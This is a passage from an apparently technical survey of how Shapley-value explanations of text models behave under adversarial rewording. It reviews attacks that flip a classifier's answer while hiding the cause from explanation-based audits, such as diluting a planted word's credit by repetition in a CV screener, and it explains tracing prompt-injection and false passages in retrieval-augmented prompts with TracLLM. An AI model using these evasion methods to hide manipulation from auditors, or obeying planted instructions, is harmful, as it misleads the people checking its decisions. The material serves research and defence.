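The attack beat both baselines on all three kinds of text, but some of the change it appeared to cause also occurred without it. On film reviews, the attack replaced 28% of the top words, while a plain rerun replaced 17%. On the shortest sentences, random replacement changed the top two words almost as much as the attack did. However, the random replacements preserved meaning less well, with an average similarity to the original sentences of 0.81, against 0.89 for the attack.

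A single explanation can change more than the averages suggest. In one symptom description, XAIFooler changed "gets" to "becomes" and "regularly" to "consistently". The model still predicted peptic ulcers, but "joint", from the phrase "joint pain", fell from third to eleventh in the explanation's ranking.

The measured success of an attack also depends on how the experimenter compares rankings. Kendall's rank correlation, for instance, gives a swap between the 40th and 41st words the same weight as a swap between the first and second. In *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* (2025), LIME's own sampling noise counted as a successful attack under the most sensitive measures. Two coarser measures, which respond mainly to the top few words, showed few or no successes except at the most lenient threshold. *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability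 Estimates* (2024) recommends considering the explainer's normal variation when choosing a measure.

TextExplanationFooler had the broadest test, covering five datasets and six model architectures, including BERT and RoBERTa. Ivankay and colleagues used it to attack Integrated Gradients, attention weights and saliency maps (the size of the model's gradient at each word). On every dataset, model and explainer, it beat a baseline that replaced random words with random synonyms. In one news item, replacing a handful of words with synonyms lowered the correlation between the old and new attributions to −0.07, while the model's confidence in the class "World" fell only from 0.99 to 0.97.

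Ivankay and colleagues also tested rewordings made for one model and explainer on other models and explainers. These lowered the correlation more than random changes did, in some cases by about 0.4 when 10% of the words had changed, but they were much less effective than a direct attack. So an attacker may not need to know which explainer the reader uses.

None of the three studies attacked Shapley values. The LIME results are the most relevant because the Shapley value is a special case of LIME with particular weights (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023, *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*). The results for gradients and attention are less relevant because those explainers don't score partial texts.

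### What random rewording does to SHAP

Two studies measured SHAP itself on reworded text. Both changed words at random, so neither estimates what a deliberate search could achieve.

Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, tested BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT classifiers on two collections of film reviews. They gave each word a 20% chance of being replaced by a synonym from WordNet, a dictionary database, and computed SHAP values with 100 model evaluations per text. Their stability score is the average cosine similarity between the SHAP values of pairs of texts with the same label. A pair's similarity is 1 when its two lists of SHAP values are proportional and 0 when they are orthogonal.

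For BERT, the score on the test portion of the shorter reviews fell from 0.1097 to 0.0945. Sakib and colleagues report that a difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. Across all the datasets, scores fell by roughly 10% to 14% for BERT and 9% to 10% for RoBERTa. DistilBERT's scores fell by 13% to 23%, but they were already close to zero (one fell from 0.0061 to 0.0047, for example).

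These numbers are weak evidence about any single explanation, because the score compares different reviews with each other, not each review with its own paraphrase. Suppose every review has the values 3 and 1, and paraphrasing changes them all to 1 and 3. The values still match across reviews, so the score stays at 1, even though every ranking has reversed. Comparing each review with its own paraphrase would give a cosine of 0.6 and reveal the change.

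The starting scores are also very low. There is little reason to expect two reviews with the same label to spread their credit in the same way, and 100 evaluations is a small number. Yang and colleagues got unstable rankings even with 200. Masking the five top-ranked tokens lowered BERT's confidence by only about two percentage points on the same test reviews, so the explanations may have contained little signal even before the rewording.

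In *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024) ran a cleaner test on three detectors that predict whether a person or a language model wrote a document. They took 305 documents of 50 to 150 words and made five versions of each by having a small language model replace one random token. They kept only the versions for which the detector's prediction stayed the same, then compared the attributions of the unchanged parts with those in the original. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

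| Detector | SHAP | LIME | Random attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa trained on ChatGPT answers (Guo) | 0.896 | 0.478 | −0.137 |
| RoBERTa trained on GPT-2 output (Solaiman) | 0.812 | 0.439 | −0.137 |
| DetectGPT, which needs no training on examples | 0.081 | 0.265 | −0.144 |

SHAP performed well on the two RoBERTa detectors. Schoenegger and colleagues used SHAP's Partition Explainer, which computes Owen values, a variant of Shapley values for players already sorted into groups. Both detectors are deterministic, so the explainer gives the same result every time it runs on the same input. The noise floor is therefore zero, and the changed word causes the whole loss of agreement.

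The low agreement in the third row probably comes from DetectGPT's own output, which varies from run to run, rather than from the rewording. Averaged over the three detectors, SHAP's agreement between reruns on unchanged documents was 0.695. The other two detectors had perfect agreement, so DetectGPT's must have been about 0.085. It was 0.081 after a word was changed, so nearly all the disagreement was there without the change.

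### How far the values can move

Lin and colleagues proved a limit on how much a small change to the input can change the explanation. For Shapley values, it is

$$\lVert \phi(x)-\phi(x')\rVert_2 \;\le\; g\cdot 2\sqrt{d}\cdot\lVert x-x'\rVert_2$$

The left side is the straight-line distance between the two lists of attributions. In the two-token example it is √(2² + 2²), or about 2.83. On the right, ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two inputs, which the theorem treats as lists of numbers, and d is the number of features. The factor g depends on the removal method:

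- With a fixed baseline value, or replacements drawn without regard to the kept features, g = L. This is the model's Lipschitz constant, the most that its score can change per unit of change in the input, anywhere in the input space.
- With replacements drawn to fit the kept features, as in language-model infill, g = L + 2BM. B is the largest absolute score the model can give. M limits how quickly the distribution of replacements can shift when the kept features change.

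The extra term in infill arises because changing a word can change both how the model processes the text and which words fill the gaps.

The factor 2√d comes from the Shapley formula, in which each value is an average of differences between two partial scores. If no partial score changes by more than s, no difference changes by more than 2s, and neither does any Shapley value. The two lists of d values are therefore at most 2s√d apart in Euclidean distance. In the two-token example, the partial scores changed by at most 2, so the limit is 2 × 2 × √2, or about 5.66. The actual change was half that.

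Lin and colleagues also ask whether another way of averaging would be more stable. Among methods whose attributions add up to the score and stay within the range of a token's actual contributions, none is less sensitive than the Shapley value by one of their two measures. An unstable Shapley explanation therefore can't be blamed on the averaging rule. They conclude that the robustness of attributions depends largely on the robustness of the model.

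The theorem gives only a weak guarantee for text. An attacker can make a change to an image as faint as desired, and the limit shrinks with the change. The smallest possible change to a text is one token, and language models represent tokens as long lists of numbers with a fixed distance between any two, so the limit never gets close to zero.

The limit can also be larger than any possible difference between two explanations. If the score is a probability, every Shapley value lies between −1 and 1, so two explanations can never be more than 2√d apart, and the theorem adds information only if L times the distance between the inputs is below 1. With L = 10 and two synonyms 0.5 apart, the limit for a 20-token text is about 44.7, while the largest possible difference is 8.9. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their limits are often far too cautious, because L describes the model's worst behaviour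 on any input. In their experiments on synthetic data, wine measurements and images, Shapley values were steadier for networks trained with a penalty on large weights. This may well hold for text too, but they did not test it.

Other researchers use lists of synonyms instead of distances. *S-GBT* (2026) aims to certify that a classifier's label stays the same for every combination of listed synonyms in a sentence. Such a certificate covers only the label, so it doesn't prevent the attack in this section. It even guarantees that any rewording from the list will meet the attacker's first constraint, which is to keep the label unchanged.

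### Whether the explainer or the model is unstable

Ivankay and colleagues conclude that the explanations lack faithfulness, since nearly identical texts with the same prediction received different explanations. The two-token example is a counterexample to this reasoning, because both of its lists of Shapley values are exact. Removing the first word lowers the score by 3 points in the original and by 1 point after the synonym swap, as the values indicate. The model used the words differently after the swap, so an explanation that stayed at 3 and 1 would have been wrong.

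*Why do explanations fail?* (2024), which classifies the ways explanations go wrong, treats instability as ambiguous. Some studies trace it to the explainer and others to the model. If a model's output changes steeply around an input, a faithful explanation should change too. Schoenegger and colleagues concede that their own test scores may understate how stable the explainers are, because a rewording can keep the label and still look very different to the detector.

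Requiring the label to stay the same still allows the classifier's confidence to change a lot. In one of ExplainFooler's examples, "a sometimes tedious film" became "a occasionally exasperating flick" in three steps. The classifier called it negative throughout, but its confidence fell from 0.98 to 0.57. The token values in a Shapley explanation of that confidence would have to sum to 0.41 less, assuming the score for the empty text stays the same. Some of what the study counted as fragility is surely a correct response to the drop in confidence.

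Sinha and colleagues tried to separate the two causes by including a BERT model that they had trained to resist synonym attacks on its answers. Its explanations were less stable than DistilBERT's, though they should have been more stable if unstable answers caused unstable explanations. On short film reviews with up to 10% of words changed, the correlation for Integrated Gradients was 0.53 under attack and 0.73 under random choice, compared with 0.65 and 0.80 for DistilBERT. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but it suggests that training a model to keep its answer doesn't make it reach that answer in the same way.

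Researchers still often treat any change in an explanation as a defect. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), which presents a method for explaining language models without Shapley values, tests explainers by turning active sentences into passive ones and checking whether matching tokens keep their ranks. A high score is a good sign only if the language model processes both forms the same way, which the ranks alone can't show.

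The cause of a changed explanation is easier to identify for Shapley values than for most explainers, because the values are fully determined by the model's scores on partial inputs. The explainer may have sampled different subsets of tokens, which adds noise. The model may treat the new words differently in texts it would plausibly receive, in which case the new explanation is correct. Or the word swap may have changed the model's scores only on the unfamiliar fragments that the removal method produces, in which case the problem is the analyst's choice of value function.

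### Comparing only inputs with similar outputs

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, want to measure an explainer's weaknesses separately from the model's. They argue that two inputs are similar only if the model treats them as similar, so their definition requires the inputs to be close and the model's logit, its raw score for the predicted class, to differ by at most δ. An explainer is robust at an input if its attributions change little, on average, across all inputs that are similar to it in this sense.

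The experiments used handwritten digits, small photographs and chest X-rays, with one accurate model and one poor model trained on each dataset. Most of the explainers were gradient-based, and none used Shapley values. Older robustness measures ranked the explainers differently on the two models. The new measure ranked them in the same order on both, as one would expect if it measured only the explainer.

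If δ is small, the rule would exclude a case like the film that went from 0.98 to 0.57. But Kiourti and colleagues chose a large δ in their experiments to capture more inputs, and their examples use a value of 5. With two classes, a drop of 5 in the predicted class's logit can lower its probability from 99.3% to 50% if the other logit stays the same.

The objection holds even when δ is zero. In the two-token example, both texts score exactly 4, so they count as similar. Their explanations are 2.83 apart, so the measure would penalize the explainer even though both explanations are exact. Two texts can have the same score but different rankings because the ranking depends on the scores of all the partial texts.

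A stricter rule could also require every partial score to be close. The 2√d argument would then limit how far exact Shapley values can move, so every exact explanation would pass. The test could still detect sampling error, but it could no longer reveal problems with Shapley values themselves.

An earlier paper, *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues, 2022), comes closer. It measures the change in the explanation relative to the change in the input, the output, or the model's internal representation. The two-token example does worst when measured relative to the output, because its output doesn't change. Measuring relative to the internal representation allows a large change in the explanation if the model processed the two texts very differently. But this requires access to the model's internals, and someone still has to decide how much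 internal change justifies a given change in the explanation.

Stability alone is also a poor goal, because an explainer that gave every token an equal share would be perfectly stable and useless. Kiourti and colleagues found a milder case in SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. It was the second most robust explainer they tested but had the lowest fidelity, meaning that its attributions were the worst guide to what happened when they removed features. Integrated Gradients was among the less robust but had higher fidelity. An analyst who chooses an explainer for its stability may therefore get one that ignores real changes in the model.

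If rewording a text changes its SHAP chart, an analyst can rerun the explainer on the original text to measure the noise, then delete the newly top-ranked words to see whether the model's score changes. If it does, the new chart is probably accurate for the new text. The section on tests gives the full procedure.

Burger and colleagues used XAIFooler to reword 300 tweets that a classifier had labelled as hate speech. The labels stayed the same, but the top-ranked word often dropped out of the top two, and in one tweet the word "thinking" rose from fifth place to first. The researchers used LIME to explain the classifier, but exact Shapley values could shift in the same way. A moderator would then see a correct explanation for one tweet, whose wording its author had chosen, and could easily mistake it for the classifier's general reason for calling such tweets hateful.

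## Inputs that change the answer while the explanation hides the cause

That moderator had the right label, but in an explanation-preserving attack the label is wrong and the explanation gives the reader no reason to doubt it. Suppose an applicant gets past a CV-screening model by planting a single word. A recruiter who finds the result odd opens the explanation, sees ordinary work-related words ranked highest, and stops looking. Without the explanation, the recruiter might have reread the CV.

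The attacker's task is the optimisation problem from the previous section with the answer and the explanation swapped. The attacker looks for a rewording x′ of the text x such that

$$c(x')\ne c(x),\qquad D\bigl(\phi(x'),\phi(x)\bigr)\le\tau,\qquad \mathrm{sim}(x,x')\ge\delta$$

where τ is the largest change in the explanation that the attacker will accept. An attacker may also let the explanation change freely, as long as the words that flipped the answer rank too low for anyone to notice. Repeating a word can achieve that.

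### Six copies of one word

Suppose the screening model adds 6 to an applicant's score if "leadership" appears anywhere in the CV and 2 if "punctual" appears, and invites everyone who scores above 4. A CV that contains each word once scores 8. Neither word's effect depends on the other, so their Shapley values are 6 and 2, and the recruiter can see that the applicant was invited because of "leadership". Without that word, the applicant would score 2 and not be invited.

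Now the applicant writes "leadership" six times. The score is still 8, because further copies add nothing. In whatever order the explainer adds the tokens, the first copy it adds raises the score by 6 and the other five add 0. Each copy comes first in a sixth of all orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1.

| | One copy | Six copies | Six copies as one group |
|---|---|---|---|
| "leadership" | 6 | 1 each | 6 |
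| "punctual" | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ranked first | "leadership" | "punctual" | "leadership" |

"Punctual" now ranks first, although it could not have brought the score above 4 alone. Four copies would have been enough to cause this, since each would get 6/4, which is less than 2. More samples would not help, because no estimation error is involved. Symmetry requires the copies to get equal shares and efficiency requires all the shares to add up to 8, so the Shapley rule allows no other division.

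Deleting the top-ranked word lowers the score from 8 to 6 but the invitation stands, which should make the recruiter suspicious. But deleting any one copy of "leadership" changes nothing. A recruiter who deletes the CV's words one at a time will find no word that decides the outcome, because the score falls below the threshold only when all six copies are gone.

Repeating a word hides its influence only to the extent that the effect saturates. If each copy of "leadership" added another 6 to the score, each would get a Shapley value of 6 and stand out in the chart. Saturation is likely when the score is a probability, because a probability can't exceed 1. Six identical words are easy to spot, but "led", "headed" and "ran the team" could share the credit in the same way.

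### Treating the copies as one group

A group Shapley value treats a set of tokens as one player, so the tokens are either all present or all absent. If the six copies are one player and "punctual" is the other, the game is the same as with a single copy, and the values are again 6 and 2.

Adding up the six individual values would also have given 6, but a group's value does not always equal the sum of its members' values. For example, if a model adds 6 when at least two of three particular words appear, each word gets 2, so the first two words sum to 4. If the analyst groups those two words, the group adds 6 by itself and the third word adds nothing, whether it is added before or after the group, so the values become 6 and 0. Whoever chooses the groups therefore has some control over the ranking.

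Copies of one word are an obvious group. For paraphrases, the analyst first has to find out which tokens can stand in for one another, and there are far too many possible groups to try them all. Pairs are cheaper to check. For two tokens a and b, compute

$$v(\{a,b\})-v(\{a\})-v(\{b\})+v(\varnothing)$$

Two copies of "leadership" give 6 − 6 − 6 + 0 = −6, and a negative result means the tokens duplicate each other. "Leadership" and "punctual" give 0 because they act independently. "Not" and "bad" in the film review give +4 because "not" changes the score only when "bad" is present. The comparison has to start from an empty text, because the result would be 0 if the other four copies of "leadership" were present. It therefore relies on the model's scores for one- and two-word texts, which may be unlike anything the model was trained on.

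A tokenizer can split credit without any copying. If a word breaks into six pieces and adds 6 only when all of them are present, each piece gets 1. The chart would look the same as the one for the copies, but deleting one piece removes the whole effect, while deleting one copy removes none of it. Chrabąszcz, Lorenc and Seweryn (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models*, score a word by averaging the values of its pieces. Averaging would give the six-piece word a score of 1 and rank it below "punctual", whereas adding gives 6. A rough ranking may be enough for choosing words to misspell, which was their purpose, but an auditor should add the values. Misspelled words matter here because changing a word's letters changes how the tokenizer splits it, as Gniewkowski, Walkowiak and colleagues (2025) note in *Precise Language Deception*.

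### Effects that cancel, and what efficiency still forces

Copying a word dilutes its credit, but credit can also cancel, as it did for "bad" in "not bad film". Suppose "punctual" scores 2 alone, a planted phrase scores −6 alone, and the two together score 8. Adding the phrase to "punctual" lifts the applicant over the threshold, but the phrase's Shapley value is (−6 + 6)/2 = 0. "Punctual" gets (2 + 14)/2 = 8, the entire score. Deleting "punctual" leaves −6 and reverses the decision, so checking the top-ranked word would seem to confirm the misleading chart.

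Efficiency does constrain the attacker. If a rewording changes the full text's score by Δ while the score of the empty text stays the same, the Shapley values must change by Δ in total. For a text of d tokens, the change is smallest when it is spread evenly, so

$$\lVert \phi(x')-\phi(x)\rVert_2\;\ge\;\frac{|\Delta|}{\sqrt d}$$

A score change of 6 moves the only Shapley value in a one-token text by 6, but in a 50-token text it can be spread so that no value moves by more than 0.12, which sampling noise could easily hide. Longer texts therefore make it easier for an attacker to conceal what caused the change.

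Software that always explains the class the model chose can remove even this constraint. Suppose two words in a review have Shapley values of 3 and 1 for "favourable", and small alterations change these to −3 and −1. The model now predicts "unfavourable", and the values for that class are 3 and 1, so the chart looks identical even though the verdict has reversed.

*Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (2018), an early study of such attacks on image classifiers, similarly conjectures that an explainer only partly describes its classifier, which lets an attacker manipulate the two separately. To test this, the study ran the attack with randomly chosen target explanations instead of the original ones, and the attack fooled the classifier about as often.

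### AdvChar, an attack that included SHAP

For text, the most direct evidence comes from *AdvChar* (Abdukhamidov, Abuhmed and colleagues, 2025). The attack changes a few characters, in ways that people barely notice, to make the classifier give a wrong answer while keeping the explanation close to that of the original text. The attacker can submit texts and see the answers and explanations, but has no access to the internals of the classifier or explainer.

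The experiments covered seven models (GPT-2, BERT, DistilBERT, Electra, CANINE, FNet and XLM-R) and three datasets: film-review sentences, news items in four topics, and Yahoo Answers questions in ten topics. The explainers were SHAP, LIME and saliency maps, so this attack, unlike the three synonym attacks in the previous section, was tested against a Shapley explainer.

The table gives the share of texts the models got wrong, averaged over the seven models. TextFooler is an older attack that ignores the explanation. The last column gives the overlap between the SHAP explanations before and after the attack, meaning what they share divided by everything in either.

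| Texts | TextFooler | AdvChar with SHAP | AdvChar with saliency maps | AdvChar with LIME | SHAP overlap, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 78% | 65% | 73% | 70% | 0.57–0.70 |
| News items | 73% | 53% | 69% | 75% | 0.59–0.72 |
| Questions | 65% | 50% | 64% | 78% | 0.61–0.69 |

SHAP was the hardest of the three explainers to attack on every dataset. Its explanations may be harder to preserve, or its ranking may have been a worse guide to the words that flip the answer, since AdvChar also uses the explainer to decide which words to alter. The table is consistent with both. With SHAP, the attack altered about two characters per film-review sentence and nearly four per news item or question. TextFooler's edits were many times larger.

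The percentages and the overlaps are separate results, and no figure measures how often a wrong answer came with an explanation that would fool a reader. AdvChar abandons a text if the word ranking moves past a set limit, so its successful attacks already keep the explanations somewhat similar. Two top-five lists that share four words have an overlap of 4/6, or 0.67. Two people who compared a random sample of charts judged them highly similar.

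AdvChar alters words that already rank high in the explanation and is designed to keep them there. In one example, which Abdukhamidov and colleagues explained with LIME, it changed one letter in each of the words "efficiency" and "affection" in a favourable line about a film. An analyst who asks which words drove the answer may well get the correct ones, and the explanation could even be faithful. It misleads because the reader takes the altered string for "affection", while the model does not process it as that word.

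This suggests that a simple defence is to convert unusual characters to ordinary ones before the text reaches the model. Abdukhamidov and colleagues found that this lowered the attack's success rate on film reviews to 22% for GPT-2, 18% for DistilBERT and 14% for BERT. Briefly retraining the models on texts with random odd symbols lowered it to about 25%. Converting characters would do nothing against an attack that uses ordinary words.

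Checking with a second explainer also looks promising. When the attack targeted SHAP on film reviews, the overlap was only 0.13 to 0.30 under LIME and 0.12 to 0.27 under saliency maps. BERT was an exception on the other two datasets, with overlaps of 0.57 and 0.62 under LIME. It is unclear whether these figures compare the second explainer's output before and after the attack or compare the two explainers with each other. If they compare the two explainers, a low overlap might be ordinary disagreement that would also appear on unaltered text.

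### The traces that ordinary attacks leave

Attackers who care only about the answer usually have to change words that matter to the model, and an explainer is likely to rank those words high. *Joint Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Interpretations* (2024) observes that in images, the most effective changes fall on the most informative regions. On film reviews, SHAP, LIME and saliency explanations overlapped with the original explanations by only 0.28 to 0.36 after an attack with TextBugger, which also targets only the answer.

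Two studies used SHAP to choose which words to attack. In one, Chrabąszcz and colleagues computed SHAP values on a small Polish classifier and altered the words it ranked highest. The most effective alterations flipped 35% of Llama-3.1-8B's correct answers on product reviews and 49% of the correct answers that Bielik, a Polish language model, gave on tweets that might contain bullying. But on medical and hotel reviews, no alteration flipped more than about 3% of Mistral-7B's correct answers.

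Gniewkowski and colleagues had less success with a stricter limit on changes to each text and a single word ranking for the whole dataset. They changed BERT's answer on at most 11% of test texts, and GPT-4o-mini's and OpenChat's answers on fewer than 8%. In one news item, replacing "state" with "commonwealth" was enough to change GPT-4o-mini's classification from world news to business. Neither study tried to preserve the explanation.

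*That Is a Suspicious Reaction!* (Mosca, Rando-Ramirez et al., 2022) presents a detector for adversarial text that removes one word at a time and records the margin, which is the logit of the class predicted for the full text minus the highest logit of any other class. In one example, a hostile film review contains the phrases "the worst trash" and "a sick joke". The margin is 6.89, and removing "worst" still leaves 3.43. An attacker replaces "worst" with "tough" and "sick" with "silly", and the classifier now calls the review positive with a margin of 4.02. Removing "tough" takes the margin to −3.64 and removing "silly" takes it to −2.75, so removing either word restores the original prediction.

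The detector is a small classifier that takes the sorted margins as input. Mosca and colleagues trained it on one combination of model, dataset and attack, then tested it on others. Its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, ranged from 68.5 to 95.9 out of 100. It scored lowest on very short film reviews, where a single word often decides the answer even without an attack.

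The test sets contained as many attacks as ordinary texts, which makes any detector's alarms look more reliable than they would be where attacks are rare. In one setting, the detector caught 95.2% of attacks and passed 89.5% of ordinary texts. If only 100 of 10,000 reviews were attacks, it would catch about 95 of them and raise about 1,040 false alarms, so only about one alarm in twelve would be a real attack.

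These margins measure the effect of removing one word from the full text, so they are not Shapley values. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* by Tuck and Verma (2025) describes a newer detector that doesn't use Shapley values either. It ranks words by the size of the model's gradient, masks the top 20 one by one, and measures how far the model's internal representation of the text moves. The representation moved about twice as far for attacked texts as for ordinary ones. Masking randomly chosen words gave almost the same ratio, so the instability seems to affect the whole text. Gradient ranking still improved detection. On RoBERTa and DeBERTa, the detector's accuracy with this ranking averaged 88.5% over 18 combinations of dataset, model and attack, and choosing words at random lowered it in every combination. Accuracy with gradient ranking stayed below 85% in five combinations, all with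 the same attack, which chooses replacement words to fit the context.

Some detectors of adversarial inputs also use SHAP values as their signal. Mosca and colleagues trace the idea to detectors of manipulated images. More recently, *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting* (2025) applies it to network traffic. A neural network learns to reproduce the SHAP values of clean traffic, and the system raises an alarm when the network reproduces those of a new input poorly. Training requires no examples of attacks.

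### Why an adversary who plans for the explainer gets past

All of these detectors rely on an attack disturbing something they measure. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting* describes this disturbance as attribution patterns that deviate from those of clean inputs. Such a deviation is reasonable to expect when the attacker ignores the explanation, but an attacker who solves the problem at the start of this section has to keep it small. If the altered text has nearly the same SHAP values as a clean text, a detector trained on clean SHAP values will accept it.

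Mosca's detector also depends on the assumption that a few words cause the whole change. The CV with six copies of "leadership" violates it. The CV scores 4 points above the threshold, and still does when one copy is removed. Removing "punctual" leaves it 2 points above. No single removal reverses the decision, so the CV looks like an ordinary text with plenty of support for its answer. Mosca and colleagues warned that defences like theirs could inspire attacks that don't rely on a few words, but they left tests against attackers who adapt to the detector for future work.

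Tuck and Verma's detector can fail even against attacks that aren't designed to evade it. Its F1 score fell from 0.943 to 0.649 when they trained it on an attack that alters characters and tested it on the one that picks words to fit the context. It generalised better between most other pairs of attacks, but all the attacks in their tests were designed only to change the model's answer.

AdvChar may not defeat all such detectors. It preserves the ranking under one explainer, but that doesn't determine how removing a single word affects the answer. Removing an altered word might restore the original answer, as it did with "tough", but it might not, because AdvChar alters the words that carried most of the evidence. Without "affection", the review loses its strongest evidence of being favourable. Neither group ran the detector against the attack.

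### Rates nobody seems to have measured

AdvChar tested only models from 2021 or earlier, all of which worked as classifiers with a fixed set of labels. The experiments on GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Bielik used newer, though not current, models and measured only whether the answer changed. There seems to be no published figure for how often an attack aimed directly at token-level Shapley values succeeds against a current language model, or for how often repeated or paraphrased words lower the ranking of the decisive words.

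A useful figure would count only texts where the answer flipped and the explanation failed to point to the cause. Multiplying the separate rates of these two events wouldn't reliably give that figure, because the texts whose answers flip most easily may be the ones whose explanations are hardest to preserve. The figure would also need to account for the explainer's noise floor, because sampling noise alone can drop a planted word from a top-five list.

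## Finding the text responsible in a long prompt

Many chatbots fetch documents from a search engine or database and add them to the prompt, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Someone who wants to know why such a chatbot gave a wrong answer may have to search 18,000 words that the user never saw. In 2024, Google's AI summaries told people to add glue to pizza sauce to stop the cheese from sliding off, because the prompt included a joke from Reddit. An attacker can cause such errors on purpose by planting an instruction to the model (prompt injection) or a false statement (knowledge corruption) in a document that the system is likely to fetch.

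The investigator has the prompt and the bad answer and wants to find the passage that produced it. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) calls this task context traceback. Shapley values suit this task if the players are passages rather than tokens. The value function v(S) is the probability that the model gives the same bad answer when the prompt contains only the question and the passages in S. Using tokens would be far too slow, because a 20,000-token prompt has 20,000 players, whereas an 18,000-word story cut into 100-word passages has only about 180.

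### Narrowing the search by halves

Even 180 players are expensive when every run involves thousands of words. TracLLM therefore works from coarse to fine, as TextGenSHAP does:

1. Halve the list of passages, then halve the halves, until there are more than K groups. K is the number of passages that the investigator wants back.
2. Estimate a Shapley value for each group, treating the group as one player.
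3. Keep the K groups with the highest values and drop the rest from the prompt.
4. Halve each remaining group and return to step 2, until every group is a single passage.

With 200 passages and K = 5, the search starts with eight groups of 25. It keeps five, splits those into ten groups of 12 or 13, and repeats this until it reaches single passages in the sixth round. Each random ordering takes one run per group, so the six rounds need at most 8 + 5 × 10 = 58 runs per ordering, compared with 200 for plain Shapley values. The runs also get shorter, because the dropped passages are no longer in the prompt.

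Any such search may drop a group that contains a responsible passage. Wang and colleagues prove that this never happens in two idealised cases, one where the bad answer appears only when every passage in some set is present, and one where it appears whenever at least one of them is. In both, a group without any responsible passage never changes the answer and gets a Shapley value of exactly zero, while a group with one gets a positive value. The proof assumes exact Shapley values, a score of 1 for the identical answer and 0 for any other, and a K at least as large as the set. It doesn't cover passages whose effects cancel, such as a false claim and its correction in the same group.

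### Passages that share the blame

When several passages are responsible for an answer, testing them one at a time can miss all of them. Suppose a model concludes "Alice is taller than Charlie" from one passage that says Alice is taller than Bob and another that says Bob is taller than Charlie. Giving the model one passage at a time finds neither, because neither supports the conclusion alone. If instead five passages each contain the same planted instruction, removing one at a time finds none of them, because the remaining copies still produce the answer, as with the six copies of "leadership".

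Shapley values take both situations into account but may split the credit. TracLLM counters this by averaging only the largest contributions. If $\Delta_{(1)} \ge \Delta_{(2)} \ge \dots \ge \Delta_{(m)}$ are a group's contributions in m random orderings, sorted from largest to smallest, its score is

$$s = \frac{1}{\beta m}\sum_{j=1}^{\beta m}\Delta_{(j)},\qquad \beta = 0.2$$

so four-fifths of the orderings don't count. In the height example, each passage raises the probability of the answer only when the other is already present, which happens in half of all orderings. If the two together raise it from 0 to 1, each has a Shapley value of 0.5 but a TracLLM score of 1. In the CV example, the score of each copy of "leadership" rises from 1 to 5, which puts it above "punctual" at 2.

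These scores no longer add up to v(N) − v(∅). In the CV, they total 32, although the score is 8. The average of the largest fifth is also biased upwards, so an irrelevant passage whose contributions vary randomly around zero will get a positive score. This does no harm as long as the responsible passages score well above the noise. On one set of questions with five planted false texts, the change raised precision from 0.78 to as much as 0.90. On planted instructions, it made only a slight difference.

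TracLLM also runs the whole search with each of the two simpler methods, which score a passage by itself or by removing it from the full prompt. It doubles the removal scores, then gives each passage the highest of its three scores.

### How TracLLM compares with plain Shapley values

Wang and colleagues tested the methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For the first three rows below, they planted an instruction five times at random places in documents that averaged between 10,600 and 18,400 words. For the last three, the model answered a question using 50 texts retrieved from a database to which an attacker had added five false ones. Every method returned five passages. Precision is the share of those passages that contained planted text, and recall is the share of all planted passages that the method found. Each cell gives precision, recall and seconds per answer.

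| Dataset | Shapley, 5 or 10 orderings | Shapley, 20 orderings | TracLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 0.68, 0.55, 456 s | 0.95, 0.78, 1,876 s | 0.94, 0.77, 404 s |
| NarrativeQA | 0.71, 0.63, 1,043 s | 0.93, 0.82, 4,280 s | 0.96, 0.85, 645 s |
| QMSum | 0.79, 0.62, 418 s | 0.98, 0.77, 1,703 s | 0.98, 0.77, 359 s |
| NQ | 0.82, 0.82, 152 s | 0.89, 0.89, 304 s | 0.89, 0.89, 144 s |
| HotpotQA | 0.75, 0.75, 146 s | 0.78, 0.78, 282 s | 0.80, 0.80, 135 s |
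| MS-MARCO | 0.71, 0.72, 108 s | 0.76, 0.76, 206 s | 0.78, 0.79, 96 s |

With 20 orderings, plain Shapley values were about as accurate as TracLLM, so the main benefit of the search is speed. On NarrativeQA, TracLLM took 11 minutes per answer and plain Shapley values took 71. The speedup was about twofold on the much shorter retrieved texts and, by a rough estimate, eighteenfold for a 40,000-word prompt. The weak results in the second column come from too few orderings. Recall is below 0.86 in the first three rows partly because an instruction that straddles two passages makes both count as planted, so there were often more than five planted passages to find.

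In the first three rows, giving the model one passage at a time was much faster than TracLLM, taking four to five seconds. Its precision was within 0.01 of TracLLM's because each planted instruction worked on its own. Removing one passage at a time reached a precision of only 0.17 to 0.21, since the other copies still worked when one was removed.

TracLLM clearly outperformed scoring passages one at a time in a test on GPT-4o-mini where two planted texts produced the bad answer only together. It found 95% of the planted passages when the texts were instructions and 91% when they were false statements, compared with 14% and 36% for one-at-a-time scoring. An investigator rarely knows in advance whether one text or several together caused the answer, which is a good reason to use TracLLM's slower search. One-at-a-time scoring is still worth running first, because it takes seconds and a clear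 hit is easy to confirm by deleting the passage.

Wang and colleagues made that check for TracLLM with three planted texts per prompt. Removing the five passages that TracLLM ranked highest cut the success rate of planted instructions from 77–96% to at most 3%. If an attacker plants more texts than the investigator asks TracLLM to return, the investigator can delete the top five passages and search again, repeating until the answer changes. With ten planted instructions, this took 2.11 runs on average, with a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.80.

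### Scoring by attention

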